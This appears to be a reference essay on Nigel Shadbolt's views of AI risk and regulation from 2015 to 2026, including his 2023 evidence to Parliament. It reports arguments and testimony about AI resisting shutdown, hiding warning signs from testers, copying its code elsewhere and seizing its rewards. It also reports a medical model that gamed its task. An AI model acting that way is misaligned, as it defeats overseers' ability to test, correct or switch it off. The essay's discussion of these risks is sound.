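# Nigel Shadbolt on AI: existential risk and present-day harms, 2015 to 2026

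## Why Shadbolt did not fear self-aware machines, 2015 to 2022

Sir Nigel Shadbolt (born 1956) is a British computer scientist at the University of Oxford. He studied philosophy and psychology at Newcastle, and in 1978 began a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, on how people organise a conversation and whether a program could do the same. He told Sinfield (2017), in *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, that he later worked on expert systems (programs that encode what a human specialist knows) at Nottingham and on the web at Southampton, then moved to Oxford in 2015 as Principal of Jesus College. In 2012 he and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded the Open Data Institute, which works on how organisations publish and share data.

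Since 2015 Shadbolt has argued in public about whether AI threatens humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also at Oxford, published a book called *Superintelligence* in 2014.

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a television interviewer that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind* (2015), the thought was prompted by an upgrade to his speech synthesiser, which had become surprisingly good at anticipating what he wanted to say. J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, dates the interview to 2 December and quotes Hawking's explanation that AI would "take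 off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter signed by Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. In much calmer terms, the signatories asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial and on getting systems to do what people want, and they did not mention extinction.

### Slivers of smart behaviour

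In a 2015 article for the Guardian, Shadbolt wrote that AI researchers had built "slivers of smart behaviour", programs that each do one thing well. His examples were IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the American quiz show Jeopardy in 2011.

In his Daedalus essay *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) tells the stories of Deep Blue and Watson at more length. Deep Blue could evaluate 100 to 200 million chess positions a second, using rules of thumb to guide its search, but transferring that skill to any other task proved much harder than winning at chess. Watson looked more promising because general knowledge is a broad subject, and IBM tried to adapt it to do a doctor's work. But that work keeps changing in task and context, and IBM ended up with assistants for routine jobs.

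Shadbolt also argued in 2015 that nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle most intellectual tasks rather than one narrow skill such as chess. He concluded that programs were not going to become self-aware and decide to remove humans.

This was a fair description of the AI of 2015 but less useful as a forecast, because "nobody knows how" gives no date. Shadbolt came closest to giving one that June, in an article about the television drama *Humans* by the Guardian's science editor, Ian Sample. (Long extracts survive in Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* and in Hot Air's *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015), the latter from 27 June.) Shadbolt complained that brilliant scientists and entrepreneurs talked as though general intelligence were only two decades away, and said a tour of the algorithms would show them "how much they are not doing".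 Sample also quoted Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, who thought human-level AI was possible but unlikely between 2025 and 2050, and increasingly likely after that. Unlike Shanahan, Shadbolt gave no odds, and his scorn for "two decades" looks poorly justified given the general-purpose systems of 2026.

### Drones, Ebola and HIV

In the Guardian article, Shadbolt also warned about what he called "dumb-smart" systems, machines with a little competence and no understanding, such as a hunter-killer drone. He argued that these simple systems become an existential risk when deployed at scale, and compared them with Ebola and HIV.

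The comparison between drones and viruses shows very well that killing on a huge scale requires no intelligence or intent. Ebola has seven genes and HIV has nine, yet HIV has killed tens of millions of people. The comparison is weaker evidence of *existential* risk. Neither virus has come near to ending humanity, even though viruses have a large advantage over drones because they copy themselves using their victims' cells. Drones need factories, fuel, spare parts and continued funding. A big enough fleet could kill an appalling number of people before any of that ran out, but extinction would take something more, such as a production line that runs without people or a war that turns nuclear. The comparison with viruses provides no evidence for either.

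In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, agreed with Shadbolt that the trouble comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart. But Bundy argued that dumb machines threaten individual people, not humanity as a whole. Bishop's view was closer to Shadbolt's: computers will never reproduce all human mental faculties, but these limited machines may still endanger humanity's existence.

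On the strict definition, Bundy seems to be right about drones. The answer changes when people connect a dumb machine to something that can already kill nearly everyone, such as a nuclear arsenal on automatic alert. Shadbolt's remarks to Sample in June allow for that case. "Can we build systems that are an existential threat? Of course we can," he said. He said people might inadvertently give such systems control over parts of their lives, and the systems might then behave unexpectedly. He ruled out only that they would do so "on their own volition".

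### Harm without volition

Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ask what happens when a system much more capable than a chess program pursues a carelessly specified goal. Their worry was never that the system would have a will of its own. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because the capture improves its score, not because it has feelings about the queen.

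Russell put the point in mathematical form in 2014. Suppose that *n* variables describe the state of the world, and people give a machine a goal that depends on only *k* < *n* of them. A machine that optimises the goal will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because this doesn't hinder the goal and may help it slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the machine can ruin it while doing exactly what they asked. In one of Russell's examples, people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic, and it finds a fast chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

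Bostrom's 2014 book adds two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful: getting resources, keeping the goal unchanged, and staying switched on. A machine that plans well will tend to avoid plans in which somebody turns it off halfway, because its goal would then go unmet. To plan this way, it needs a lot of ability and a model of the world that includes itself, which is much less than an inner life. Russell told the World Economic Forum that by "general purpose AI" he means systems that can do, or very quickly learn to do, any human intellectual task at least as well as people can.

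The objection applies directly to the sentence in Shadbolt's article about programs that become self-aware and decide to remove us. Shadbolt was rebutting a film plot there. Even if the rebuttal is entirely correct, a badly specified goal would be just as dangerous.

In the passage on dumb-smart systems, however, Shadbolt already accepts that a machine does not need a mind to threaten humanity, since he thinks mindless drones could do so. His phrase about systems doing things "we don't expect" would fit in one of Russell's lectures.

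The underlying disagreement between Shadbolt and Bostrom is about whether people could still intervene. The machines that worried Shadbolt are simple, and become dangerous when people build thousands of them or connect them to something important, which people can choose not to do. Bostrom describes a machine that plans so well that people who notice the mistake can no longer correct it. Shadbolt set that machine aside only because nobody knew how to build it, so his case against Bostrom, apart from the talk of volition and self-awareness, is a forecast about general intelligence.

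The lack of a general theory of AI also offers less protection than it seems to. Shadbolt told Sinfield in 2017 that researchers had no sense of what such a theory would look like, and in the same interview he called human beings "an existence proof" of a system that knows how to solve problems. Evolution produced human beings without a theory. Engineers who train large networks on data might likewise produce abilities that none of them designed or could explain.

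### "Natural stupidity"

Shadbolt told Sample in 2015 that "the danger is not artificial intelligence, it's natural stupidity", and he was still using the line five years later. In a 2018 interview with the Guardian, he applied the same idea to killer robots, saying they would come about only if people were "stupid enough". He also discussed jobs and chatbots that would imitate people after their deaths.

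Shadbolt had given Sinfield a fuller answer about jobs the year before, pointing out that automatic dispensers replaced thousands of petrol-pump attendants, many of whom moved to the tills. He expected substantial losses in some areas, but on the whole he expected "translocation", with workers moving to different jobs. There would be new work in care and services, and a new profession he called algorithmic accountants, who would check data for bias and decisions for fairness.

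*The Digital Ape*, which Shadbolt published in 2018 with Roger Hampson, an economist and public servant (the two later wrote *As If Human*), sets these ideas in a long history of tools. It describes how making hand-axes reshaped early humans' hands and brains, and treats the smartphone as the present-day hand-axe. Its view of AI is close to that of the Guardian article. Shadbolt and Hampson write that machines "have no selves", in a passage quoted in EducationWorld's *The Digital Ape*, and that they are "bad at generalising", though superhuman at certain tasks. Kirkus Reviews' *The Digital Ape* highlights their prediction that it will be a long time before anyone need worry about self-aware AIs, "let alone jealous or malevolent ones". They were more afraid of natural stupidity over the next fifty years. They also note that people control the supply of silicon and aluminium, "and the power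 switch". According to Oxford's Department of Computer Science's *The Digital Ape published today*, the book's message is that humans will continue to control machines, and that the important question is how they exercise that control.

The book's reviewers did not examine the power switch closely enough. Bostrom's point about staying switched on applies directly, but only to a machine able to plan around its operators, so the dispute again depends on the forecast. Even much simpler machines could be hard to switch off. Shadbolt and Hampson write that algorithms run "significant parts of our lives", and people will hesitate to use a switch that would also stop the payments system or the hospital. It is also unclear who controls the switch. The book says a "dozen white American businessmen" dominate AI through corporations answerable only to themselves. If that is right, very few humans control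 the machines. Shadbolt and Hampson saw this and thought it the more urgent problem, which is a reason to read the book as a warning about ownership at least as much as a reassurance about robots.

In *AI and the human factors*, an October 2018 review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Johri found the dismissal of a robot uprising reasonable but pointed out that an argument based on present machines cannot rule out one in the future.

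Shadbolt described his fears most fully in an interview with Thought Economics, *Sir Nigel Shadbolt on Open Data & AI* (Shah, 2020). The website's archive dates the interview to 27 October 2020, which fits his mention of a current public health emergency. He said he had never been afraid of "the machines waking up and deciding to do away with us". He was afraid that people would, in a "bone headed way", deploy systems where they did not belong or without thinking through the consequences. He also disliked the idea of a national race against Chinese AI. His greatest fear was that the public would despair, believing the technology had become too complicated for ordinary people to do anything about.

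Shadbolt's model for how to act on AI was British embryology. The people behind the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, had thought about the ethical questions before the science was settled. His other precedent was the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which he saw as imperfect but enough to prevent the worst. This way of thinking goes back to Newcastle, where the moral philosopher Mary Midgley taught him. In the 2017 oral history, he credited her with making him think about the limits of science and the ethical questions it raises.

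These precedents may suit some kinds of AI better than others. An embryology regulator inspects a small number of clinics at known addresses. Shadbolt had told Sinfield that digital weapons are different because people copy the toolkits and pass them on, so very small groups can get hold of them. A licensing regime might still work for AI that only a handful of companies can afford to build. It would do much less to control cheap drones, which had worried him most in 2015.

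Shadbolt's remark in the 2020 interview that "the goals of our systems are our goals" shows how he differs from Russell more clearly than anything about machines waking up. In Russell's view, nobody can take this for granted, because the goal people write down is seldom all that they want. The two men largely agree on the danger, since a badly specified goal is one kind of unintended consequence, but they disagree about the remedy. Shadbolt looks to wiser deployment, norms and law. Russell wants these too, but he also wants a different kind of machine, one that remains uncertain about what people want and so has a reason to let them correct it. "Natural stupidity" is a slightly unfortunate name for the problem because it suggests that clever and careful people would be safe from it, when they too often leave something out of a specification.

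### The 2022 essay

The Daedalus essay is Shadbolt's most careful discussion of general intelligence before ChatGPT. He describes existing systems as "species" of narrow AI that fill niches, and judges that general intelligence is unlikely to be developed, or to emerge, "any time soon". He gives more specific reasons than in 2015. Neural networks perform poorly on data that differ from their training data, as when a face-recognition system trained on one population is used on another. They transfer skills poorly between tasks that aren't closely related. They also have only a "thin tissue of grounding" in the world, which he calls the single largest obstacle.

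The largest language model he discusses is GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He notes that people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks, but the essay treats it mainly as a basis for commercial services. His view of general intelligence does not change, although GPT-3's adaptability might seem to weaken the claim that skill does not transfer.

Shadbolt still lists self-awareness among the things machines lack, together with emotions, a personal history and an understanding of other minds, but he no longer treats any of these gaps as permanent. He writes that such awareness might appear in future species of AI, since the human brain proves that it can exist, and that the refusal to credit machines with general intelligence "cannot be an in-principle embargo". He calls present systems "in themselves purposeless", but describes a line of research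 that aims to create machines with goals of their own by giving robots something like the body's self-regulation.

The earlier reply also applies to that last phrase, because a system with no purposes of its own will still pursue the one it has been given. In the essay, Shadbolt also quotes Patrick Winston, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us." Shadbolt gives the octopus as an example, but Winston's view is difficult to reconcile with Shadbolt's tests for general intelligence, which rely heavily on human traits such as bodies, feelings and a sense of self. If Winston was right, a machine could fail most of those tests and still plan, persuade and write software better than the people in charge of it.

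Near the end, Shadbolt returns to the drones he discussed in 2015, listing them with AI weapons that attack computer networks, generate deepfakes and guide munitions. He expects these weapons to have "dangerous and lethal capabilities", and says that regulation, ethics and law must accompany the science. He does not call them an existential risk this time.

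## ChatGPT and the evidence to Parliament, February 2023

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language). By February 2023, people had used it to write speeches for the House of Commons, and the Commons Science and Technology Committee was holding an inquiry into how Britain should govern AI. Shadbolt gave evidence to the committee on 22 February with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton and a member of the government's AI Council. Their answers are the last part of the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for that day.

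ChatGPT does not seem to have surprised Shadbolt much. He told the MPs that researchers "kind of knew that was a possibility decades ago", given enough data and computing power. That account is a little generous, since in his own 2022 essay he had treated GPT-3 mainly as a basis for commercial services. Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford (the transcript has "Michael"), was franker about the surprise, saying in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January that language models had "massively improved on what people thought would be possible". Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, appeared together, and both told the MPs that AI might one day kill everyone. Shadbolt's evidence four weeks later was almost entirely about other subjects.

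### Data as feedstock

Shadbolt said that everybody was talking about algorithms, but "their feedstock—their absolute requirement—is data". A language model learns which words tend to follow which others, so its output reflects whatever is common in its training text, and it can't learn what the text leaves out. Shadbolt gave the example of PaLM, a Google model, and said that half of its training data came from social media, simply because social media offers a huge amount of text in many languages.

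*Understanding LLMs* (2024), a survey, lists social media first among the six kinds of source for PaLM's 780 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), but it gives no shares, so it doesn't settle the figure. Half is plausible for a Google model of the time. According to *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a different model, 50% of that model's training data was dialogue from public forums. The researchers chose that mix to make the system good at conversation, so abundance is not the only reason a company might use such text.

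Google has since become less forthcoming. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of training text, the company named only broad categories of data for the successor, PaLM 2, such as web documents, books, code and conversation. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 downloadable model releases. Only three met their standard for disclosing how much of the training data came from each domain. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, disclosure got worse in 11 and better in six. They did not cover closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. An MP who wanted to know how much of a new model's training data came from social media would usually have trouble finding out, which is a point in Shadbolt's favour.

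Biased data were a problem before AI. Shadbolt recommended Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, about data that skew outcomes against women, and mentioned road-safety data and the mannequins in cars. If the mannequins have men's bodies, engineers who make a car safer for the mannequins make it safer for men, even if nobody intends to favour men. Dawn Butler, one of the MPs, gave the example of the body mass index, which its inventor derived from measurements of men. Hall thought that nobody could clean up the health service's old data, and that waiting to do so would mean never starting. Butler replied that people were dying because of the bias. Shadbolt agreed with Butler that the skew is already in the data, but did not say whether the data had to be cleaned first.

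Osborne had explained in January that even perfect data would not remove all bias. Amazon had to admit in 2018 that its hiring algorithm preferred men to women with identical CVs, and that may have been a case of bad data. Osborne's other example was a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It started pushing children in, and was soon rescuing them every other day. Like Russell, Osborne was warning about badly specified goals, which cleaner data will not fix. Cohen added that a model too simple to represent the real cause of something will use a crude one instead. If there are few female chief executives in its data, it predicts that women don't do that sort of job.

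Shadbolt accepted that bias also comes from designers and from how people use a system, but most of his proposals concerned data. This matters for the comparison with January because the argument about extinction also starts from the dog's mistake.

### Deepfakes, phones and patients' records

Near the end of the session, Shadbolt said it had neglected deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. He said that AI systems which fool one another could "subvert the very processes we hold dear", and called this contest an arms race. Forgers can practise against each new detector, so the next fakes are harder to spot.

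Shadbolt gave no examples and offered no specific remedy, but the committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, included examples in its interim report that August. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes how a forger can animate a picture of a politician so that the politician appears to say almost anything, and how a cloned voice might get past a bank's telephone security. The committee called such material a significant threat to elections, though it did not cite an election that a deepfake had swung.

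Shadbolt's most concrete proposal of the morning concerned phone apps. Apps constantly send data about their users to companies that model people's behaviour and preferences, and outsiders struggle to find out where it goes because developers encrypt the software that sends it. He suggested barring developers from encrypting the destination of the packets (the small units in which data travels) unless they have an overriding security reason. This would reveal who receives the data first, but a regulator would still need the power to inspect that company's records to learn what it does with the data and who buys it.

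Shadbolt worked at the Open Data Institute but did not argue for publishing everything. "I am not an open data revolutionary", he told the MPs. He described a spectrum from personal data to data that anyone should be able to use, and thought that much more could be at the open end. Google built its search engine on links that other people had put on open web pages. During the pandemic, publishers let researchers mine scientific papers by computer for the first time.

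At the other end of the spectrum, he praised OpenSAFELY, a project run by Ben Goldacre that lets researchers study NHS patient records. The records stay behind the health service's firewalls. Researchers send their analysis to the data and get back only anonymised results. Shadbolt thought adding AI could make the system "enormously beneficial".

A trained model is much riskier to release than a table of averages. Islam and Zaman mention earlier experiments in which researchers recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from a model's output. If someone trained a model on patient records and then took it outside the firewall, some of the records might go with it. The health service would have to keep the model inside too, or test it very thoroughly for leaks.

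### Who gets to test the models

Shadbolt also worried about the concentration of computing power. Universities had done much of the original AI research, but their access to the machines they now needed was "not organised terribly systematically". He wanted university groups to be able to "kick the tyres on these systems" as hard as the companies' own researchers do. Otherwise the public has to rely largely on what a company says about where its models fail.

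This was his main reason for wanting sovereign capability, a country's ability to build and test AI without depending on foreign companies. He recalled the Alvey programme of the 1980s, Britain's response to Japanese plans for a new generation of computers. At the time, Britain still had computer makers such as ICL.

Hall used the same phrase mostly to mean a British large language model, as did Adrian Joseph of BT, who spoke on an earlier panel of company witnesses. Hall did not want the NHS and the intelligence services to rely on foreign technology. Joseph thought that without such a model Britain would have "handed over control" to the big technology companies. Shadbolt supported Hall, but the country could get a British model without getting independent testing. Researchers who knew all about a British model would still know very little about the faults of an American one. To test the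 American model properly, they need computing power, as well as access that only its owner can give.

OpenAI showed how much this matters three weeks later, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Even a university with a supercomputer could have tested GPT-4 only from the outside. The government acted on both problems. It announced new computers for research, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was a real gain, though it depended on the companies' continued agreement.

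### Explanations, tests and rules

A black box is a system whose inner workings don't explain why it produced a particular result. Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that AI must be like this, and said that people should demand explanations. Graham Stringer, another MP, asked whether he meant that people could understand everything going on in the machine. Shadbolt said he didn't, because large models are statistical and some indeterminacy will remain. He wanted to know in general how they reach their conclusions and where they are weak. He thought companies could meet this demand without giving away their secrets, by describing what the algorithm does or showing that it meets a set of benchmarks. That made the demand fairly modest, since a benchmark score doesn't explain how a system reached its results.

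The best evidence for the stronger demand came in January from a witness, Manish Patel, who runs the medical AI company Jiva.ai. He described an algorithm that had excellent results at finding breast cancer in scans. When people examined how it worked, they found that it relied on one corner of the image, where the diagnosis was written. More tests on similar scans would only have confirmed the excellent results.

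But explanations may not be available when people most want them. Cohen said that many practitioners expect the most capable models to be black boxes. Hall wanted auditors to start testing systems that nobody can explain, without waiting for the research. Medical researchers in Birmingham told the committee that explainability should not be an absolute requirement for a tool proven safe and effective. The committee's final report of May 2024 was closer to Hall's position. Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) quotes its advice that regulators should "prioritise testing and verifying their outputs", while also trying to establish how the systems arrived at them.

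Shadbolt's model for testing was civil aviation, where engineers put flight software through "extraordinary testing regimes", though he didn't think all AI needed this. The comparison works well for a system with a narrow job in a hospital or a power station, but less well for a chatbot, because engineers can't list everything people might ask it to do. Flight software also doesn't behave better because it is being tested. Cohen thought a machine much smarter than people would avoid raising any "red flags" while they could still switch it off, so a lot of testing would not help much. Stephen Metcalfe, the MP who had asked about pulling the plug, considered this unrealistic.

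Shadbolt preferred the British legal tradition of dealing with harms to "omnibus" regulation that tries to anticipate every use, because nobody yet understood the unintended consequences. The British approach is sensible when the harm is limited and the courts can put it right, but it is no use against a harm that nobody survives. He nevertheless welcomed the MP Katherine Fletcher's suggestion of rules that an AI must obey from the start, and compared it to the way medical ethics had to develop concepts such as brain death and informed consent. He also urged Britain to take part in the "often unglamorous work" of international standards bodies, where China was putting in a lot of effort, and to create a data standard to go with the existing one for AI.

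The committee's chair, Greg Clark, finally asked for one top recommendation. Shadbolt chose data literacy, and added that the government should not forget the data ecosystem, the Open Data Institute's term for the people, rules and systems involved in collecting, sharing and using data. Data literacy responds to the fear he had described in 2020, that the public would despair of understanding the technology. It was still a slightly odd choice, because it will not help anyone trace an encrypted packet or get a university more computing power.

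The Open Data Institute published an account of Shadbolt's evidence that covers literacy and openness at length but leaves out deepfakes and malware. The Institute explained that data assurance, which Shadbolt had mentioned to the MPs only in passing, would help people judge how far to trust a dataset. It added its own suggestion that new kinds of institution might help oversee how companies use data.

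### Cows, humans and malware

Fletcher had put the extinction question to the company panel while Shadbolt was in the room. In Fletcher's example, people ask a very clever planning algorithm to cure climate change. The algorithm works out that cows are a major cause and, because it controls the makers of cattle feed over the internet, gets rid of the cows before anyone notices. Fletcher asked what would stop such a system from deciding to remove humans, and whether anybody would know how to turn it off.

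Hugh Milward of Microsoft did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. Jen Gennai of Google was less worried than Fletcher, because humans set an AI's objective, choose its data and monitor it. But in Fletcher's example, humans had set the objective and left something out. Joseph relied on other AI systems to check the results and on a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can override, what the system does. That is a better answer, as long as the person notices the problem in time.

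Fletcher was following up evidence that the committee had already heard from Cohen, who began with dog training. A dog has to do what its owner wants to get treats, unless it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the bag of treats. Developers train some AI systems with rewards in broadly the same way. Cohen argued that the algorithm that makes a weak system obedient would lead a much stronger one to seize control of its own rewards, then put as much energy as it could get into protecting them and leave none for people. As in Russell's argument, the machine doesn't need to be self-aware for this to happen.

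Cohen limited the claim to systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. A system that only predicts would not behave this way, and one that imitates a human would be no more likely to take over than that human. He wanted the law to forbid the dangerous designs and leave the rest alone. The weakest step in his argument is probably the assumption that a machine trained with rewards will pursue the reward itself. It might instead pursue something that usually accompanied the reward in training, which could be harmless or just as bad.

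Osborne also thought the bleak scenario realistic, and said that advanced AI could threaten humans as humans had threatened the dodo. He took some hope from nuclear arms control, but none from the race between companies and between America and China. Neither witness claimed to know when this might happen. Cohen saw a small chance of something like it within five years, and a chance that it would take another 60. He thought the uncertainty was a reason to prepare early, whereas Shadbolt had once treated the fact that nobody knew how to build such a machine as a reason not to worry.

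None of the MPs asked Shadbolt directly whether AI could kill everyone, but he returned to Fletcher's question himself during an answer about democracy and values, and called it "very interesting". His example of a self-serving system was malware, harmful software that infects computers and copies itself, sometimes with the help of machine learning. He had made the same point with Ebola and HIV in 2015, and malware illustrates it better than drones did because it reproduces on its victims' machines. It also resembles part of Cohen's scenario. When Metcalfe asked about pulling the plug, Cohen replied that a devious AI might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about.

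Malware doesn't work out a long-term plan against the people trying to remove it, and Shadbolt did not discuss a system that could. His evidence therefore neither supports nor rebuts Cohen's. The two sides agreed on much else. Osborne had also warned the MPs about bias, privacy and lost jobs, and saw no need to choose between addressing those problems and addressing the risk of extinction. They disagreed mainly about when the law should act. Shadbolt would mostly let regulators respond to harms as they learn about them, while Cohen would ban a class of machine before anyone builds it.

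The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used both testimonies in its interim report, which lists twelve challenges for governing AI. It cited Shadbolt on computing power and black boxes, and Cohen and Osborne on the twelfth, the "existential challenge". Elsewhere, the committee warned readers not to regard AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". This warning is close to Shadbolt's position in 2015. It does not adequately answer Cohen's argument, just as Shadbolt's article did not adequately answer Bostrom's.

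## The charge of doom-mongering and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

Warnings about extinction became front-page news soon after Shadbolt gave evidence to Parliament. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American charity, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British Computer Society replied in July with a letter whose signatories called AI a force for good and not an existential threat. It is unclear whether Shadbolt signed either the May statement or the Society's letter.

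In an undated interview, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*, Shadbolt was glad that the public was discussing AI. But he found "the extraordinary amount of doom-mongering" worrying, because it distracts people from managing AI "here and now". The interview probably dates from later in 2023. He refers in it to the government's principles-based approach to regulation, which ministers set out in March of that year, and the questions fit a series on hopes and fears for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) that the Academy ran ahead of the 2024 elections.

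### Bad actors, second-hand data and embryos

Shadbolt's main fear in the interview was that people would use AI for bad ends. He thought AI no more open to misuse than any other technology, since people are always the ones who use it. That doesn't follow, because some technologies add much more than others to what a bad actor can do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took a system designed to propose medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. People gave the system its instructions, but few people could have produced that list without it.

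Misuse is also one of the two main routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues find in the literature, usually through engineered diseases or chemical weapons. The other is an AI system that pursues goals at odds with human interests. So the doom-mongers' warnings included large-scale versions of what Shadbolt feared most.

Shadbolt also worried about training data. Researchers can remove one kind of source from the data and see how the model's behaviour changes, and he said such studies show how much high-quality data matters. But developers had already used so much of the available text that they might start training models on the output of other models. Since models tend to reproduce what is common, rare material would get scarcer with each new model and mistakes would accumulate, a problem researchers call model collapse. The danger is real, but developers can avoid it by keeping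 human data in the mix and by checking some machine-made data, such as solutions to mathematical problems, before using it.

Shadbolt recommended the Warnock Committee as an example for regulating AI. The committee, which the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984, led to the embryology regulator he had praised in 2020. He admired its conversations with religious groups, doctors, regulators and the public, which he thought had made it possible to foresee outcomes. But Parliament did not pass the resulting law until 1990, twelve years after the first IVF baby was born, whereas OpenAI released a much better model less than four months after ChatGPT.

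The committee's best-known recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about doom-mongering. Warnock and her colleagues proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory, when nobody could yet keep one alive that long. Researchers did not get close to the limit until 2016. If Warnock is the model, it is sensible to make rules for a machine that nobody can build yet.

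### The distraction argument

Many people made Shadbolt's complaint in 2023, including the editors of the journal Nature. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a formal argument, which begins with four effects of talking about existential risk:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
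- politicians concentrate their legislation on future AI.

The remaining premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the only question is whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these claims. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the worry. Technology executives had plenty of influence before anybody discussed extinction, and academics and campaigners signed the May statement too. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

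One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and California is a convenient example for their side. The co-authors concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against a machine trying to take over.

Shadbolt's remark requires less to be true than the formal version does. He has to assume that attention is limited, that talk of doom takes some of it away from present problems, and that those problems deserve it more. He needs the last assumption because moving attention from a smaller danger to a bigger one isn't a mistake. Whether extinction is the bigger danger depends on how likely it is, so a complaint about distraction can't replace an argument about the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the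 Nature editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

A related argument turns Shadbolt's slogan about natural stupidity into a policy. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. People have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so they need not spend much on studying machines that take over. But if "failings" covers every error that might lead to disaster, including a researcher's failure to foresee what a new kind of machine will do, the claim is true but doesn't help people decide what to fix. They would still have to study the possible disasters to find out which errors matter.

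### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk draw the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. They assigned each participant either to a control group, which read no headlines, or to one of three groups that read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a single style so that only the content would differ. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

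The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Participants thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

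One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and showed no such effect (the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction), so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

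This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about biased algorithms, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. The main results also come from separate ratings, so a participant could rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, give a different reason to doubt that warnings about extinction were drawing public attention away from everything else. They argue that such warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

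None of this shows what happens inside governments, which have limited budgets, staff and parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on political agendas, funding and regulators. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure effects on any of these.

### Bletchley Park

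The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. The countries present, including China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Several governments and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its own testing.

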